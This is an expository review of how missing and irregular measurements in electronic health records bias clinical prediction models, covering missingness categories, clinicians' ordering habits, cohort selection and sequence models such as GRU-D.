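# Missing and sparse data in electronic health records as a source of bias in clinical prediction models

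## How clinical records are made and what counts as missing

An electronic health record (EHR) is a digital record of a patient's care, including time-stamped test results, vital signs, prescriptions, diagnoses and notes. Hospitals keep these records for treatment and billing. Researchers reuse them to build clinical prediction models, which are statistical or machine-learned rules that estimate a patient's risk of having a condition now or developing an outcome later. Most measurements in an EHR exist because a clinician chose to make them, so a model trained on these records can learn from those choices as well as from the results. Whether that helps or harms the model's predictions depends a good deal on why particular measurements are missing.

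Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and spends the night on a ward. Staff record his temperature, pulse and blood pressure and send blood for a white cell count. Nobody orders a lactate, a blood test for signs that tissues are starved of oxygen, as happens in shock. A model that predicts death in hospital has an input for lactate, and for this man the cell is empty. The model's developers could fill in a typical value, or they could treat the gap as a mild sign of good health, on the assumption that a worried doctor would have ordered the test. But the cell would also be empty if a clinic had measured his lactate that morning and the result had never reached the hospital.

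### From the bedside to the table

Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and recommendations for electronic health records data extraction and preparation*, describe three steps in preparing hospital data. First, staff type in entries and devices send readings to a database. Engineers then copy the database into a simpler store, and researchers turn that copy into a table they can use to fit a model. In a clinical trial, researchers specify in advance what to measure and how, whereas on a ward this depends on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. Ward staff also learn things, for instance by talking to the patient, that never enter the system.

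Research on this problem often uses two public databases. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from one Boston hospital. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers emergency and intensive care patients from 2008 to 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive care stays. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) introduced eICU, which has about 200,000 stays from 208 US hospitals. MIMIC reflects only one hospital's practices, but researchers can use eICU to compare practices between hospitals.

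The laboratory file in MIMIC is a list with one row for each measurement, so a test that nobody ran leaves no row. Neither database has an empty cell for our patient's lactate. The gap appears only when a researcher arranges the events in a grid of patients, tests and hours. Most of that grid will be blank, because even a blood test repeated every morning fills only one hourly cell in 24, leaving 96% empty, and many tests are done far less often. Vital signs are denser, but MIMIC has frequent ones only for the time a patient spends in intensive care (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Diagnoses are sparse too. The hospital can bill at most 39 per stay, so in a table with a column for each of 1,000 diagnosis codes, at least 96% of the columns are zero for any stay.

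### Three kinds of empty cell

Values are most often missing from a record because a clinician saw no need for the test. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, distinguish this from missing data in the usual sense, because nobody intended to collect the value. Some go further and argue that no value exists for a test that was never ordered. Sisk and colleagues give the example of a patient with a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, and another with no readings, whose pressure stayed normal throughout. A researcher who filled the second patient's gap with the average of the recorded values would be using readings from people whose pressure gave someone a reason to check it. The gap can also be informative in itself. Sisk and colleagues cite work by Agniel and colleagues in which the timing of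 a laboratory test predicted death better than its result did.

A test result can also exist but be unavailable to researchers. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) distinguishes values that failed to reach the system after the laboratory ran the test from measurements that staff judged unnecessary. Telling these cases apart may require checking clinical notes and ordering systems. MIMIC-IV stores clinicians' orders in a separate table, but with little detail about each order. Orders do not help when another provider did the test. US patients often use several healthcare organisations, and Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, notes that researchers often cannot link records across them. A lactate test done at an outside clinic leaves neither an order nor a result in the hospital's data, so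 researchers using only those data cannot distinguish it from a test that nobody wanted.

Missing diagnoses are harder to spot, because a table of codes usually has a 1 where the record contains the diagnosis and a 0 where it does not. In *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026) give the example of diabetes, where a 0 may mean that the patient has no such diagnosis or that a physician made the diagnosis but it never got into this record. They call these cells "unknown unknowns", in contrast to the "known unknown" of a laboratory test whose result is visibly absent. Williams adds that a 0 may also mean nobody looked for the disease. Because structured records rarely document that a clinician looked for a condition and did not find it, he distinguishes a "strong no", based on plenty of information, from a "weak no", based on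 very little.

A "no" for a condition is weaker evidence of its absence when the patient was seen less often. In Williams's example of 79,354 patients with type 2 diabetes in one healthcare organisation, the number of earlier encounters available to establish a patient's medical history ranged from 2 to 1,437, with a median of 22. A patient with two encounters has had few chances to receive a code for any condition. The number of encounters matters more for recording depression and breathlessness than for hypertension, because they come and go and involve more judgement.

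*Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* collects studies that compared family doctors' records with an independent assessment of the same patients. In 21 Dutch practices, Janssen and colleagues counted any trace of anxiety in the record, whether a code, a drug, a referral or a phrase in the notes. They found one for only 16.5% of the patients who had an anxiety disorder, while 97.2% of patients without the disorder had no such trace. Anxiety is probably close to the worst case, but the asymmetry seems to be general. According to a *Data Resource Profile* of the main UK primary care research database, researchers have to treat an absent disease code as absent disease and will miss cases as a result, even though the codes that do appear tend to be right.

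### Rubin's three categories

Statisticians classify gaps differently, by what the chance of a gap depends on. The scheme goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examined when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the missing values and still draw correct conclusions about the quantities under study. In the notation used here, $M$ equals 1 when a measurement was made and 0 when it was not. For a whole table, $M$ is the pattern of ones and zeros. The complete data, including the outcome, consist of the part that the record contains, $D_{obs}$, and the part that it lacks, $D_{mis}$.

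Values are *missing completely at random* when the pattern depends on nothing in the data:

$$P(M \mid D_{obs}, D_{mis}) = P(M)$$

If a porter drops a tray of blood tubes, and which tubes were on the tray had nothing to do with the patients, the lost results are a random sample of all results.

They are *missing at random*, a notoriously misleading name, when the pattern may depend on recorded values but on nothing further:

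$$P(M \mid D_{obs}, D_{mis}) = P(M \mid D_{obs})$$

Suppose a hospital's protocol is to measure lactate in every patient aged 70 or over and in nobody younger. The gaps are systematic, but once we know a patient's age, which is in the record, the unseen lactate value has no further bearing on whether the test was done.

Values are *missing not at random* when the probability that they are missing still depends on $D_{mis}$ after we account for $D_{obs}$. For example, a doctor orders a lactate test because the patient looks grey and clammy, but nobody records the patient's appearance. Such patients tend to have high lactate, so the test is more likely to be ordered when its result would be high. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) explicitly includes such cases, allowing missingness to depend on other unobserved variables as well as on the missing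 value itself.

Statisticians have disagreed about whether data are missing at random because they define the term in two ways. Rubin's original condition concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require the equality to hold for every pattern that could occur. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) recount a published exchange between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about a data set where any value could have gone missing, with a probability that depended on the value, but by chance none had. Heitjan said the data were missing at random and Diggle said they were not, and each was correct under his own definition. The stricter definition suits prediction better, since a model will be used on future patients whose gaps nobody has seen yet.

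The data can only partly reveal which category applies. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) examined this in MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston database. The researchers trained models to predict whether a given variable would be absent, using the other variables and the patient's outcome. The models' AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.69 to 0.999 and were above 0.84 for seven of the nine variables with gaps. Some of that accuracy reflects tests that go missing together. For example, a missing bilirubin strongly predicted a missing sodium, which could happen even if both gaps were unrelated to the patient's condition. Still, scores that high make it hard to believe that the values are missing completely at random. The scores cannot separate "at random" from "not at random", because that would require the missing values.

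### Why "informative" and "not at random" are different properties

Rubin was concerned with estimating quantities such as an average or the effect of one variable on another. Someone building a prediction model instead asks whether the presence or absence of a measurement helps to predict the outcome. When it does, the missingness is *informative*. To see how one of the two properties can hold without the other, we need a way to score predictions.

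The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. It depends only on the ranking, so a model can have a high AUROC even if every risk it predicts is twice the true risk. In a well-calibrated model, the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. For each prediction, log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better, and the true probabilities give the lowest loss on average.

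In an invented example, the hospital that orders lactate strictly by age admits 500 patients aged 70 or over, of whom 60 die, and 500 younger patients, of whom 20 die. The lactates are missing at random. A model given only the measurement indicator $M$ for lactate, without the lactate value or the patient's age, will learn to predict a 12% risk of death where a lactate exists and 4% where it does not. Its AUROC is 0.64, against 0.5 for a model that assigns everyone the average risk of 8%, and its log loss is 0.267, against 0.279. Both models are perfectly calibrated. The absence of a test can therefore predict survival even when the values are missing at random and the model has no physiological data. If the age group is also an input, the indicator adds nothing, because it carries the same information.

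A fair objection to this example is that the indicator may have become informative only because leaving out age changed the category of missingness. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, stress that Rubin's categories hold relative to a chosen set of variables. The lactates are missing at random when that set includes age, but they may not be when age is left out. If older patients tend to have higher lactates, the indicator is then correlated with the missing value.

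*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives an example that avoids this without dropping any variable. A model predicts severe brain injury after trauma from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. Patients with a brain injury are often unable to say what they take. Suppose the injury alone determines whether an answer is recorded, and the training data include everyone's eventual diagnosis. The diagnosis then belongs to $D_{obs}$, and the drug history is missing at random by the formula above. At the bedside, though, the model has to predict the diagnosis, and a blank drug history is evidence of a brain injury.

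Conversely, values can be missing not at random without their absence predicting the outcome. In a variant of an example from the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a ward scale might fail for the heaviest patients. Weights would then be missing not at random, but if the outcome had nothing to do with weight, the gaps would not predict it.

The literature often treats informative missingness and missingness not at random as the same thing. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) equates "not at random" with "cases where the missingness carries information", and Sisk and colleagues write that informative presence implies a not-at-random process. This is defensible if the information is about the unmeasured value itself, but not if it is about the outcome being predicted. The two are easy to confuse because both are present in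 the case of the grey, clammy patient.

Catoire and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a model can estimate. The first is the probability of the outcome given the recorded values, $P(Y \mid X_{obs})$, and the second also conditions on which values were recorded, $P(Y \mid X_{obs}, M)$. The two are the same when missingness is uninformative. When it is informative, the second allows more accurate predictions, at least while the measurement process stays the same. In simulations of five missingness mechanisms, the best achievable error was identical for both targets under two mechanisms and lower for the second under the other three.

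The second target is also easier to learn. The records show which values each patient has and which are missing, so a model can learn directly how patients with a given pattern fared, whatever caused the pattern. Estimating the first target, such as the risk at a lactate of 4 regardless of who ordered the test, requires averaging over everyone with a lactate of 4, including patients whose lactate nobody measured. That average depends on assumptions about why the test was not ordered, which the recorded data alone cannot confirm. Without those assumptions, a model trained on the data tends to include clinicians' ordering decisions in its predictions.

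## Why sick patients are measured more, and at different times

A patient falls ill and sees a clinician, who suspects a cause and orders a laboratory test. The result may prompt a second test or a treatment, and some treatments require further tests. Sicker patients go through more of these steps, so they have more measurements, often at unusual hours. But the steps also depend on staffing, payment rules and habit, which differ between hospitals even when the patients are alike.

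### From symptoms to a first test

The 58-year-old man with a fever had to get to the hospital before anyone could measure anything about him, and distance can prevent that. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) cites dozens of studies in which cancer patients who lived far from treatment centres had less screening.

Payment rules affect whether a doctor takes a measurement during a visit. In *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use*, Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) compare blood pressure readings in two countries. The British payment scheme encouraged family doctors to take a reading from everyone each year, while the Dutch one rewarded yearly readings only for patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes. The presence of a reading was therefore a fair sign of chronic disease in Dutch records but indicated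 almost nothing in British ones. Verheij and colleagues say that guidelines, referral rules and workload also affect whether a reading is taken, but they do not estimate by how much.

In an emergency department, staff may order the first tests before a doctor suspects any particular illness. Li, Scowen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering*, interviewed staff at a large Australian department where triage nurses ordered most of the tests under a local guideline. Doctors added tests later, sometimes after seeing the first results. One senior doctor said the department tested everybody's urine, and a more junior one conceded that some orders might be habit. In a department like this, the presence of a white cell count in the record is mainly evidence that the patient came through triage, while a test added later by a doctor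 is better evidence of what the doctor was worried about.

Doctors also order many tests in groups. A doctor who wants a haemoglobin level usually orders a full blood count, which also measures white cells and platelets. *The effect of displaying laboratory test prices on physicians’ ordering behaviour* (2025), a review of European studies, describes packages of tests that hospitals repeat automatically every day, or order again when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. Li and colleagues cite a simulation study in which standard admission order sets led doctors to order more unnecessary tests, apparently because the tests were listed.

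The doctor's workload seems to matter less. Martini, Monas and Hodgson (2026), in *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department*, studied 287,925 visits to a US department that assigned patients to doctors automatically, in rotation. The predicted chance of a CT scan fell from 38.7% for a doctor's first patient of the day to 36.8% for the seventeenth. Most earlier studies found that doctors order more imaging when they are busy. But many of them measured crowding across a whole department, and crowded days may bring different patients as well as busier doctors.

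### Repeat tests, treatment and local routine

Doctors often repeat a test because the last result was abnormal, so the number of tests and the time between them partly reflect the patient's illness. Treatment also leads to more testing. For example, doctors measure the blood level of vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, only in patients who are receiving it. The test itself is therefore a sign that someone already suspected a serious infection, whatever the result.

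Repeat testing also varies a great deal between hospitals. *Electrolyte Testing Variability Among Critically Ill Children With Viral Bronchiolitis* (Snyder, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 US children's hospitals, using 23,776 intensive care stays by children under two who had this viral chest infection and did not need a mechanical ventilator. The share of stays with at least one electrolyte test (sodium, potassium and similar salts in the blood) ranged from 47% at one hospital to 100% at another. Children who received none of the drugs that disturb electrolytes had much lower odds of being tested. After adjusting for those drugs, length of stay, severity, insurance and other recorded characteristics, the researchers attributed 32% of the remaining variation in testing to differences between hospitals, and 44% for testing on more than one day.

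Those figures probably overstate the role of local habit somewhat. The severity score came from administrative data and may have missed differences in how ill the children were. The data also left out bedside tests, so a hospital that relied on them would appear to test less than it did.

Adjusting for differences between patients can widen or narrow the variation between practices. *Variation in the use of primary care-led investigations* (2024) examined which English patients had a blood test in general practice before a cancer diagnosis. With the extreme 5% of practices excluded, the odds of a test were 4.3 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom before adjustment for patient characteristics, and 6.3 times as high after it. In *Temporal trends and practice variation of paediatric diagnostic tests in primary care* (2024), rates at UK practices ranged from 0 to 2,249 tests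 per 1,000 child-years before adjustment for age, sex and deprivation, and from 424 to 732 after it. Some of those practices had very few children, so chance probably accounts for part of the unadjusted range.

The differences do not seem to come mainly from doctors' personalities. In *The Hidden Influences*, Shashar, Ellen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 146 primary care doctors in southern Israel and compared their use of 17 services, including laboratory tests, scans and referrals. Willingness to take risks, fear of malpractice suits, empathy and two measures of how the doctors coped with uncertainty together explained 2.3% of the variation. Patient characteristics explained 18.9%, and about 60% was not explained by anything the researchers measured. Some of that 60% probably reflects differences in patients' health rather than arbitrary choice, because the patient characteristics were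 averages for each doctor's list, such as the percentage with diabetes, and averages miss a lot of illness.

In the single emergency department that Martini and colleagues studied, differences between doctors accounted for only 2% to 5% of the variation in imaging. The studies cover different tests and settings, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with local routine mattering more than individual doctors' temperament.

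### What the clinician sees and the record lacks

When a doctor orders a test out of concern, the reason for the concern often goes unrecorded. Agniel and colleagues note that an order placed at 4 am may reflect the doctor's experience and intuition, the patient's main complaint and usual state of health, and the physical examination. Hospitals rarely store this information as coded data. Order forms may also omit the reason, as they did for every individual order in *Real-World Utilization of Tissue-Free ctDNA MRD Testing in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026), a study of a blood test for traces of remaining cancer.

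The values are then missing not at random, as with the grey, clammy patient in the previous section, and invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Take 100 patients whose records are identical, with the same age, temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Ten of them look grey and clammy, and their lactates average 4 millimoles per litre. The other 90 look well and average 1.5. Doctors test nine of the first group and 18 of the second, choosing at random within each group. The average lactate among the 27 tested patients is

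$$\frac{9 \times 4 + 18 \times 1.5}{27} \approx 2.3,$$

and among the 73 untested patients it is

$$\frac{1 \times 4 + 72 \times 1.5}{73} \approx 1.5.$$

A researcher cannot close this gap by adjusting for the recorded data, because the recorded data are the same for all 100 patients. If the nurses had recorded which patients looked unwell, the same lactate values would be missing at random.

Vital signs can carry the same kind of information, even though staff measure them in every patient. Nurses can take extra readings when a patient worries them, and Agniel and colleagues cite research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. The nurses presumably took more readings because they had noticed something that the vital signs did not yet show.

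### Timing against results in two Boston hospitals

Agniel and colleagues measured how much information the ordering pattern contains. They took all 669,452 patients who had any contact with two large Boston hospitals in one year, 2005 to 2006, leaving out only those over 89 or with no recorded age or sex. They checked whether the record showed each patient as alive three years after that year ended. The study covered 272 laboratory tests, each with a numerical result and at least 1,000 patients.

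In the first analysis, the researchers ignored the test results and checked only whether having each test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. They found an association for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests were among those most strongly associated with death. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included tests for cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen (used to screen for prostate cancer), which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. People who attend check-ups tend to be well enough to do so, and probably look after themselves in other ways. A rule that more tests mean a sicker patient would therefore be wrong for about one in 12 of the tests.

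The second analysis compared a test's result with its timing. For each patient and test, the researchers picked one occasion at random, along with the most recent earlier occasion if there was one. One model used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. Another used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. Both also used age, sex and race.

The paper's main example is the white cell count, one of the first tests for our feverish patient. Across all hours of the day, 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one, as a doctor would expect. But patients whose normal count came from a time when doctors rarely order the test survived less often than patients whose abnormal count came from a time when doctors often order it.

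| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | A year or more after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The Sunday and Wednesday figures are statistically indistinguishable, but the other two contrasts are large. Patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous count were far more likely to die than patients with an abnormal count after a year without a count.

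The researchers had enough pairs of consecutive tests to fit these models for 210 of the tests. For 36 of those, neither the result nor the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the remaining 174, or 68%. For 127 tests, a model with both predicted survival better than a model with either one alone, so in most cases the timing added information to the result. When the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing was the better predictor for 56 of 70 tests.

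The advantage of timing over results depends heavily on knowing when the previous test took place. When only one test occasion per patient was used, the best single predictor was a timing variable for 48% of tests and the result or its flag for 51%. With two occasions, it was a timing variable for 62% and the result or its flag for 32%, and the interval between tests was the most useful variable. The interval is plausibly informative because a doctor who repeats a blood test within hours is usually monitoring a problem.

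Each comparison also involves only one kind of test. A sick patient's other results might provide much of the same information as the timing of the white cell count, but the study was not designed to test this. Some of the time-of-day effect could be biological, because certain blood values rise and fall over 24 hours.

### Whether 4 am means the same thing elsewhere

Agniel and colleagues explain the 4 am result by the fact that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. This is probably too simple, because hospitals often draw routine blood before the morning round, so an early sample may show only that the patient has been admitted. In the Boston data, the early white cell counts were much more likely to come from inpatients, and adjusting for this explained some, but not all, of the association with survival.

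Colacci, Loffler and colleagues (2026), in *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients*, looked at 3.6 million blood draws on general medical wards in 18 Ontario hospitals. They left out emergency departments, intensive care and the first 24 hours of each stay, when blood draws are usually urgent. Overall, 30.3% of draws took place between 4 and 7 am, but the share ranged from 6.9% to 69.4% across hospitals. Colacci and colleagues think staffing, workflow and doctors' habits probably explain the range. Patients with at least one early draw were only slightly sicker on admission than the rest, with a median severity score of 20 compared with 17.

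The same time stamp can therefore mean different things at different hospitals. A 5 am sample is routine at the hospital with 69.4% but unusual at the one with 6.9%, where someone may well have been worried about the patient. The study did not track patient outcomes, so it cannot confirm that early samples predict death better at the second hospital, but the hour is probably not equally informative at both.

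Tan, Getzen and colleagues (2023), in *Informative missingness*, studied which laboratory results were missing for 69,939 patients with COVID-19 at 15 healthcare sites in three countries, and how this varied by site and over time. Some tests tended to be present or absent together, reflecting how clinicians order them. The researchers also related the patterns to hospitals' capacity to treat patients, which changed during the pandemic. They concluded that trends in missing results might help identify severe cases, a more tentative finding than the one from Boston.

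At seven of the 15 sites, the same analysis found problems in how the site had converted its data to the study's common format. Some gaps that looked like clinical decisions may therefore have been processing faults.

### Selecting patients with enough data

Researchers often handle gaps by keeping only patients with reasonably full records. Since sick patients have fuller records, this skews the study towards them. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured the link between sickness and record completeness in 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at one of three New York hospitals. To measure health independently of how full the record was, they used the rating that an anaesthetist gives each patient before the anaesthetic, based partly on seeing the patient in person. Ratings in the study ranged from 1 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens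 life).

The researchers then counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had a laboratory result or a medication order. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, patients rated 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients rated 1, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders. A quarter of all patients had no laboratory results that year, and more than half had no medication orders. A study that required at least one of each would exclude most of the patients, and disproportionately the healthy ones.

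Some healthy patients also have full records. The sample included 1,802 patients who were either women in labour after uncomplicated pregnancies or living organ donors, nearly all of them healthy. They averaged 6.5 days with laboratory results, almost twice the figure for everyone else, because antenatal care and donor assessment require blood tests. A minimum-data rule could therefore leave a cohort with many very sick patients, a good number of pregnant women and few people in between. Rusanov and colleagues did not build such a cohort, so the size of the distortion in a real study can only be inferred. However, a prediction model developed mostly on sicker patients is likely to overestimate the risk for healthier ones, unless its inputs account for the difference.

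Dropping the rule is not always better. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) reran a pneumonia study for which they already had reliable answers. When they defined pneumonia loosely, errors in a minority of cases shifted the death rate substantially. Narrowing the group brought the results closer to the truth, but they warned that a much narrower group might have its own hard-to-estimate biases.

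Researchers who pool data from many institutions sometimes apply the same kind of rule to whole sites. In *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data* (2023), the share of COVID-19 inpatients with a recorded temperature ranged from 0% to 100% across 67 US data partners, with a median of 41.4%. Hospitals take nearly every inpatient's temperature, so most of the missing readings must have been taken but never reached the shared database. The researchers excluded partners that lacked more than 70% of the key measurements. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it selects institutions by how well they export data, and a model trained on the remaining institutions will learn their ordering habits.

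## How sequence models take in measurement patterns

Training a prediction model means adjusting its parameters to lower its average loss on past patients. The loss depends only on the predictions and the outcomes, so an accurate prediction gets the same loss whether it came from a patient's blood chemistry or from a doctor's decision to test the blood. If the pattern of test orders helps predict the outcome, training favours a model that uses it. Most models have access to this pattern, including many whose developers did not supply it as an input.

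### Why the lowest loss requires the pattern

For a model that may use evidence $E$ about each patient, the true probability $P(Y \mid E)$ gives the lowest expected log loss. That minimum equals the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid E)$, a measure of how uncertain the outcome remains once we know $E$. Now compare a model that uses only the recorded values with one that also uses the measurement indicators. Their lowest possible losses differ by

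$$H(Y \mid X_{obs}) - H(Y \mid X_{obs}, M) = I(Y; M \mid X_{obs}) \geq 0.$$

The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is the information $M$ adds about the outcome beyond the recorded values. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $M$ adds nothing. In the earlier example of a hospital that tests lactate strictly by age, it equals the fall in log loss that the indicator alone produced. Catoire and colleagues state the result for any score that a forecaster can optimise only by giving the true probability.

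Training a model only on patients with complete data does not remove the influence of measurement patterns. As Catoire and colleagues explain, such a model estimates risk among fully measured patients. If doctors order the full set of tests only for patients who worry them, then at a lactate of 2 the model estimates the risk for patients who have that lactate and also worried their doctors.

The best predictor can also be very complicated, because $d$ variables have $2^d$ possible patterns of missing values, and the best predictor may be a different function of the recorded values for each pattern (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021, *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*). Ten variables give 1,024 patterns, and 33 give more than eight billion. Researchers can fit a separate model to each pattern when there are only a few. Otherwise a single network has to cover all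 of them, and architectures differ in how they take $M$ as input.

### Masks and time gaps in recurrent networks

In the mid-2010s, researchers often used recurrent neural networks for hospital time series. A recurrent network processes a record one time step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the steps so far. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old summary to keep. A standard GRU needs a value for every variable at every step, which hospital records rarely contain.

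Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, adapted the GRU to records with gaps. Their model, GRU-D, receives two descriptions of the ordering pattern along with the values. One is the mask $m_t^d$, the measurement indicator for variable $d$ at step $t$. The other is the time since the variable's last measurement. If $s_t$ is the clock time at step $t$, this gap is

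$$\delta_t^d = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the first step} \\ s_t - s_{t-1} & \text{if } m_{t-1}^d = 1 \\ s_t - s_{t-1} + \delta_{t-1}^d & \text{if } m_{t-1}^d = 0. \end{cases}$$

GRU-D turns the gap into a decay factor between 0 and 1,

$$\gamma_t^d = \exp\{-\max(0,\; w_d\,\delta_t^d + b_d)\},$$

where training sets $w_d$ and $b_d$ for each variable. When staff measured the variable, the network receives the real value. Otherwise it receives a mixture of the last value, $x_{last}^d$, and the variable's average in the training data, $\bar{x}^d$:

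$$\hat{x}_t^d = m_t^d x_t^d + (1 - m_t^d)\left[\gamma_t^d x_{last}^d + (1 - \gamma_t^d)\,\bar{x}^d\right].$$

The mixture of the last reading and the average moves towards the average as the reading gets older. Che and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the body tends to bring many quantities back to a normal level.

For example, a patient's last lactate might be 4.0 in a dataset where the average is 1.8. If the learned decay factor halves every six hours, then after six hours without a new test it is 0.5, and the network's input is $0.5 \times 4.0 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 2.9$.

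| Hours after the last lactate test | Mask | Decay factor | Input to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not used | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.35 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.94 |

The time gaps also fade the network's memory. Before each step, GRU-D multiplies every number in the hidden state by a decay factor of its own, which can depend on the gaps of all the variables. The mask then goes directly into the gates. One of them is

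$$r_t = \sigma(A\,m_t + B\,\hat{x}_t + C\,\hat{h}_{t-1} + b),$$

where $\hat{h}_{t-1}$ is the faded hidden state, training sets $A$, $B$, $C$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The other gate and the proposed new summary have similar formulas. Because of the term $A\,m_t$, the network can respond to the fact that someone ordered a lactate, whatever the result. A real lactate of 1.8 and a filled-in 1.8 give the same $\hat{x}$ but can lead to different predictions.

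Nobody measured lactate for the man with a fever from the first section, so there is no last value to decay from. *In-Advance Prediction of Pressure Ulcers via Deep-Learning-Based Robust Missing Value Imputation* identifies this as a weakness of GRU-D on very sparse data. The network still receives the time gap, which the formula above counts from the start of his record, so it can learn what it means when a patient goes 14 hours without a lactate measurement.

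Che and colleagues tested GRU-D on 19,714 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, using the first 48 hours to predict later death in hospital. An ordinary GRU with missing values replaced by averages had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the mask and time gaps to its inputs raised this to 0.838, and GRU-D reached 0.853. On PhysioNet 2012, a public set of intensive care records, the three AUROCs were 0.816, 0.823 and 0.842. The improvement from adding the mask and time gaps is fairly direct evidence that the measurement pattern helped. GRU-D's further gain is harder to interpret because it also changes the filled-in values and how the network discards earlier information.

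Lipton and colleagues had already appended a mask, filling the gaps with zeros, but Che and colleagues argued that appending one could also do harm. They created gaps in 378 complete recordings of hand gestures, varying how strongly the gaps correlated with the type of gesture. When the correlation was strong, GRU-D and the GRU with the appended mask did about equally well. When it was weak, the mask made the ordinary GRU worse, while GRU-D still performed well. The researchers nevertheless warn that GRU-D may gain little, or fail, where missingness is uninformative.

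### Recovering the mask from filled-in values

Even when developers leave out the mask, the values they use to fill gaps can reveal which measurements are missing. If the laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place and developers fill missing results with the average, 1.83, every 1.83 in the table represents a test that nobody ran. If they instead carry the last value forward, a blood pressure that stays at exactly 127 for nine hours probably reflects one reading and eight hours without another, because real readings fluctuate.

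Le Morvan and colleagues proved that, for almost any filling rule and whatever caused the gaps, a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data can predict as well from the filled-in table as from the values and the mask together. On a graph of lactate against white cell count, for example, patients with both results are scattered. If a rule fills in missing lactates from the white cell count, all patients without a lactate lie on a single curve. Almost no fully measured patient falls exactly on that curve, so a patient's position shows whether the lactate was measured. The same reasoning applies with more variables.

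*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) showed that filling in missing values with the average can lead to the best possible predictor. Statisticians have traditionally warned against this because it distorts estimates of averages and effects. *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, 2021) explains that someone estimating an effect wants filled-in values that are close to the truth, but for prediction with plenty of data, filled-in values work best when a model can easily tell them from real ones.

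The condition "plenty of data" matters because, as Le Morvan and colleagues note, the function a model must learn from a filled-in table may have sudden jumps and need very many examples. Even if the outcome depends linearly on the complete values, filling gaps with constants can require a different linear rule for each of the $2^d$ patterns of missing values among $d$ variables. The gesture experiment is consistent with this. Networks that received only averages or carried-forward values did about equally well however strongly the gaps were correlated with the gesture, so they apparently recovered little of the pattern of gaps from 378 recordings.

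Other kinds of model may recover the measurement pattern more easily. In Che and colleagues' MIMIC-III experiment, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.829 both with and without the mask. One possible explanation is that a tree can isolate a filled-in 1.83 with one cut just below it and another just above, so the mask added no information. Another is that the forest was poor at using the pattern in either form. Even without the mask, a model may still use what clinicians chose to measure.

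### Records as sequences of events

Many newer models don't use the grid. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, define an event stream as a list of events in time order, each with a time, a type and a value. For the man with a fever, the stream might contain a temperature of 38.9 at 22:10 and a white cell count at 23:05, but it would contain nothing about lactate. Such a stream needs no hourly bins or filled-in values.

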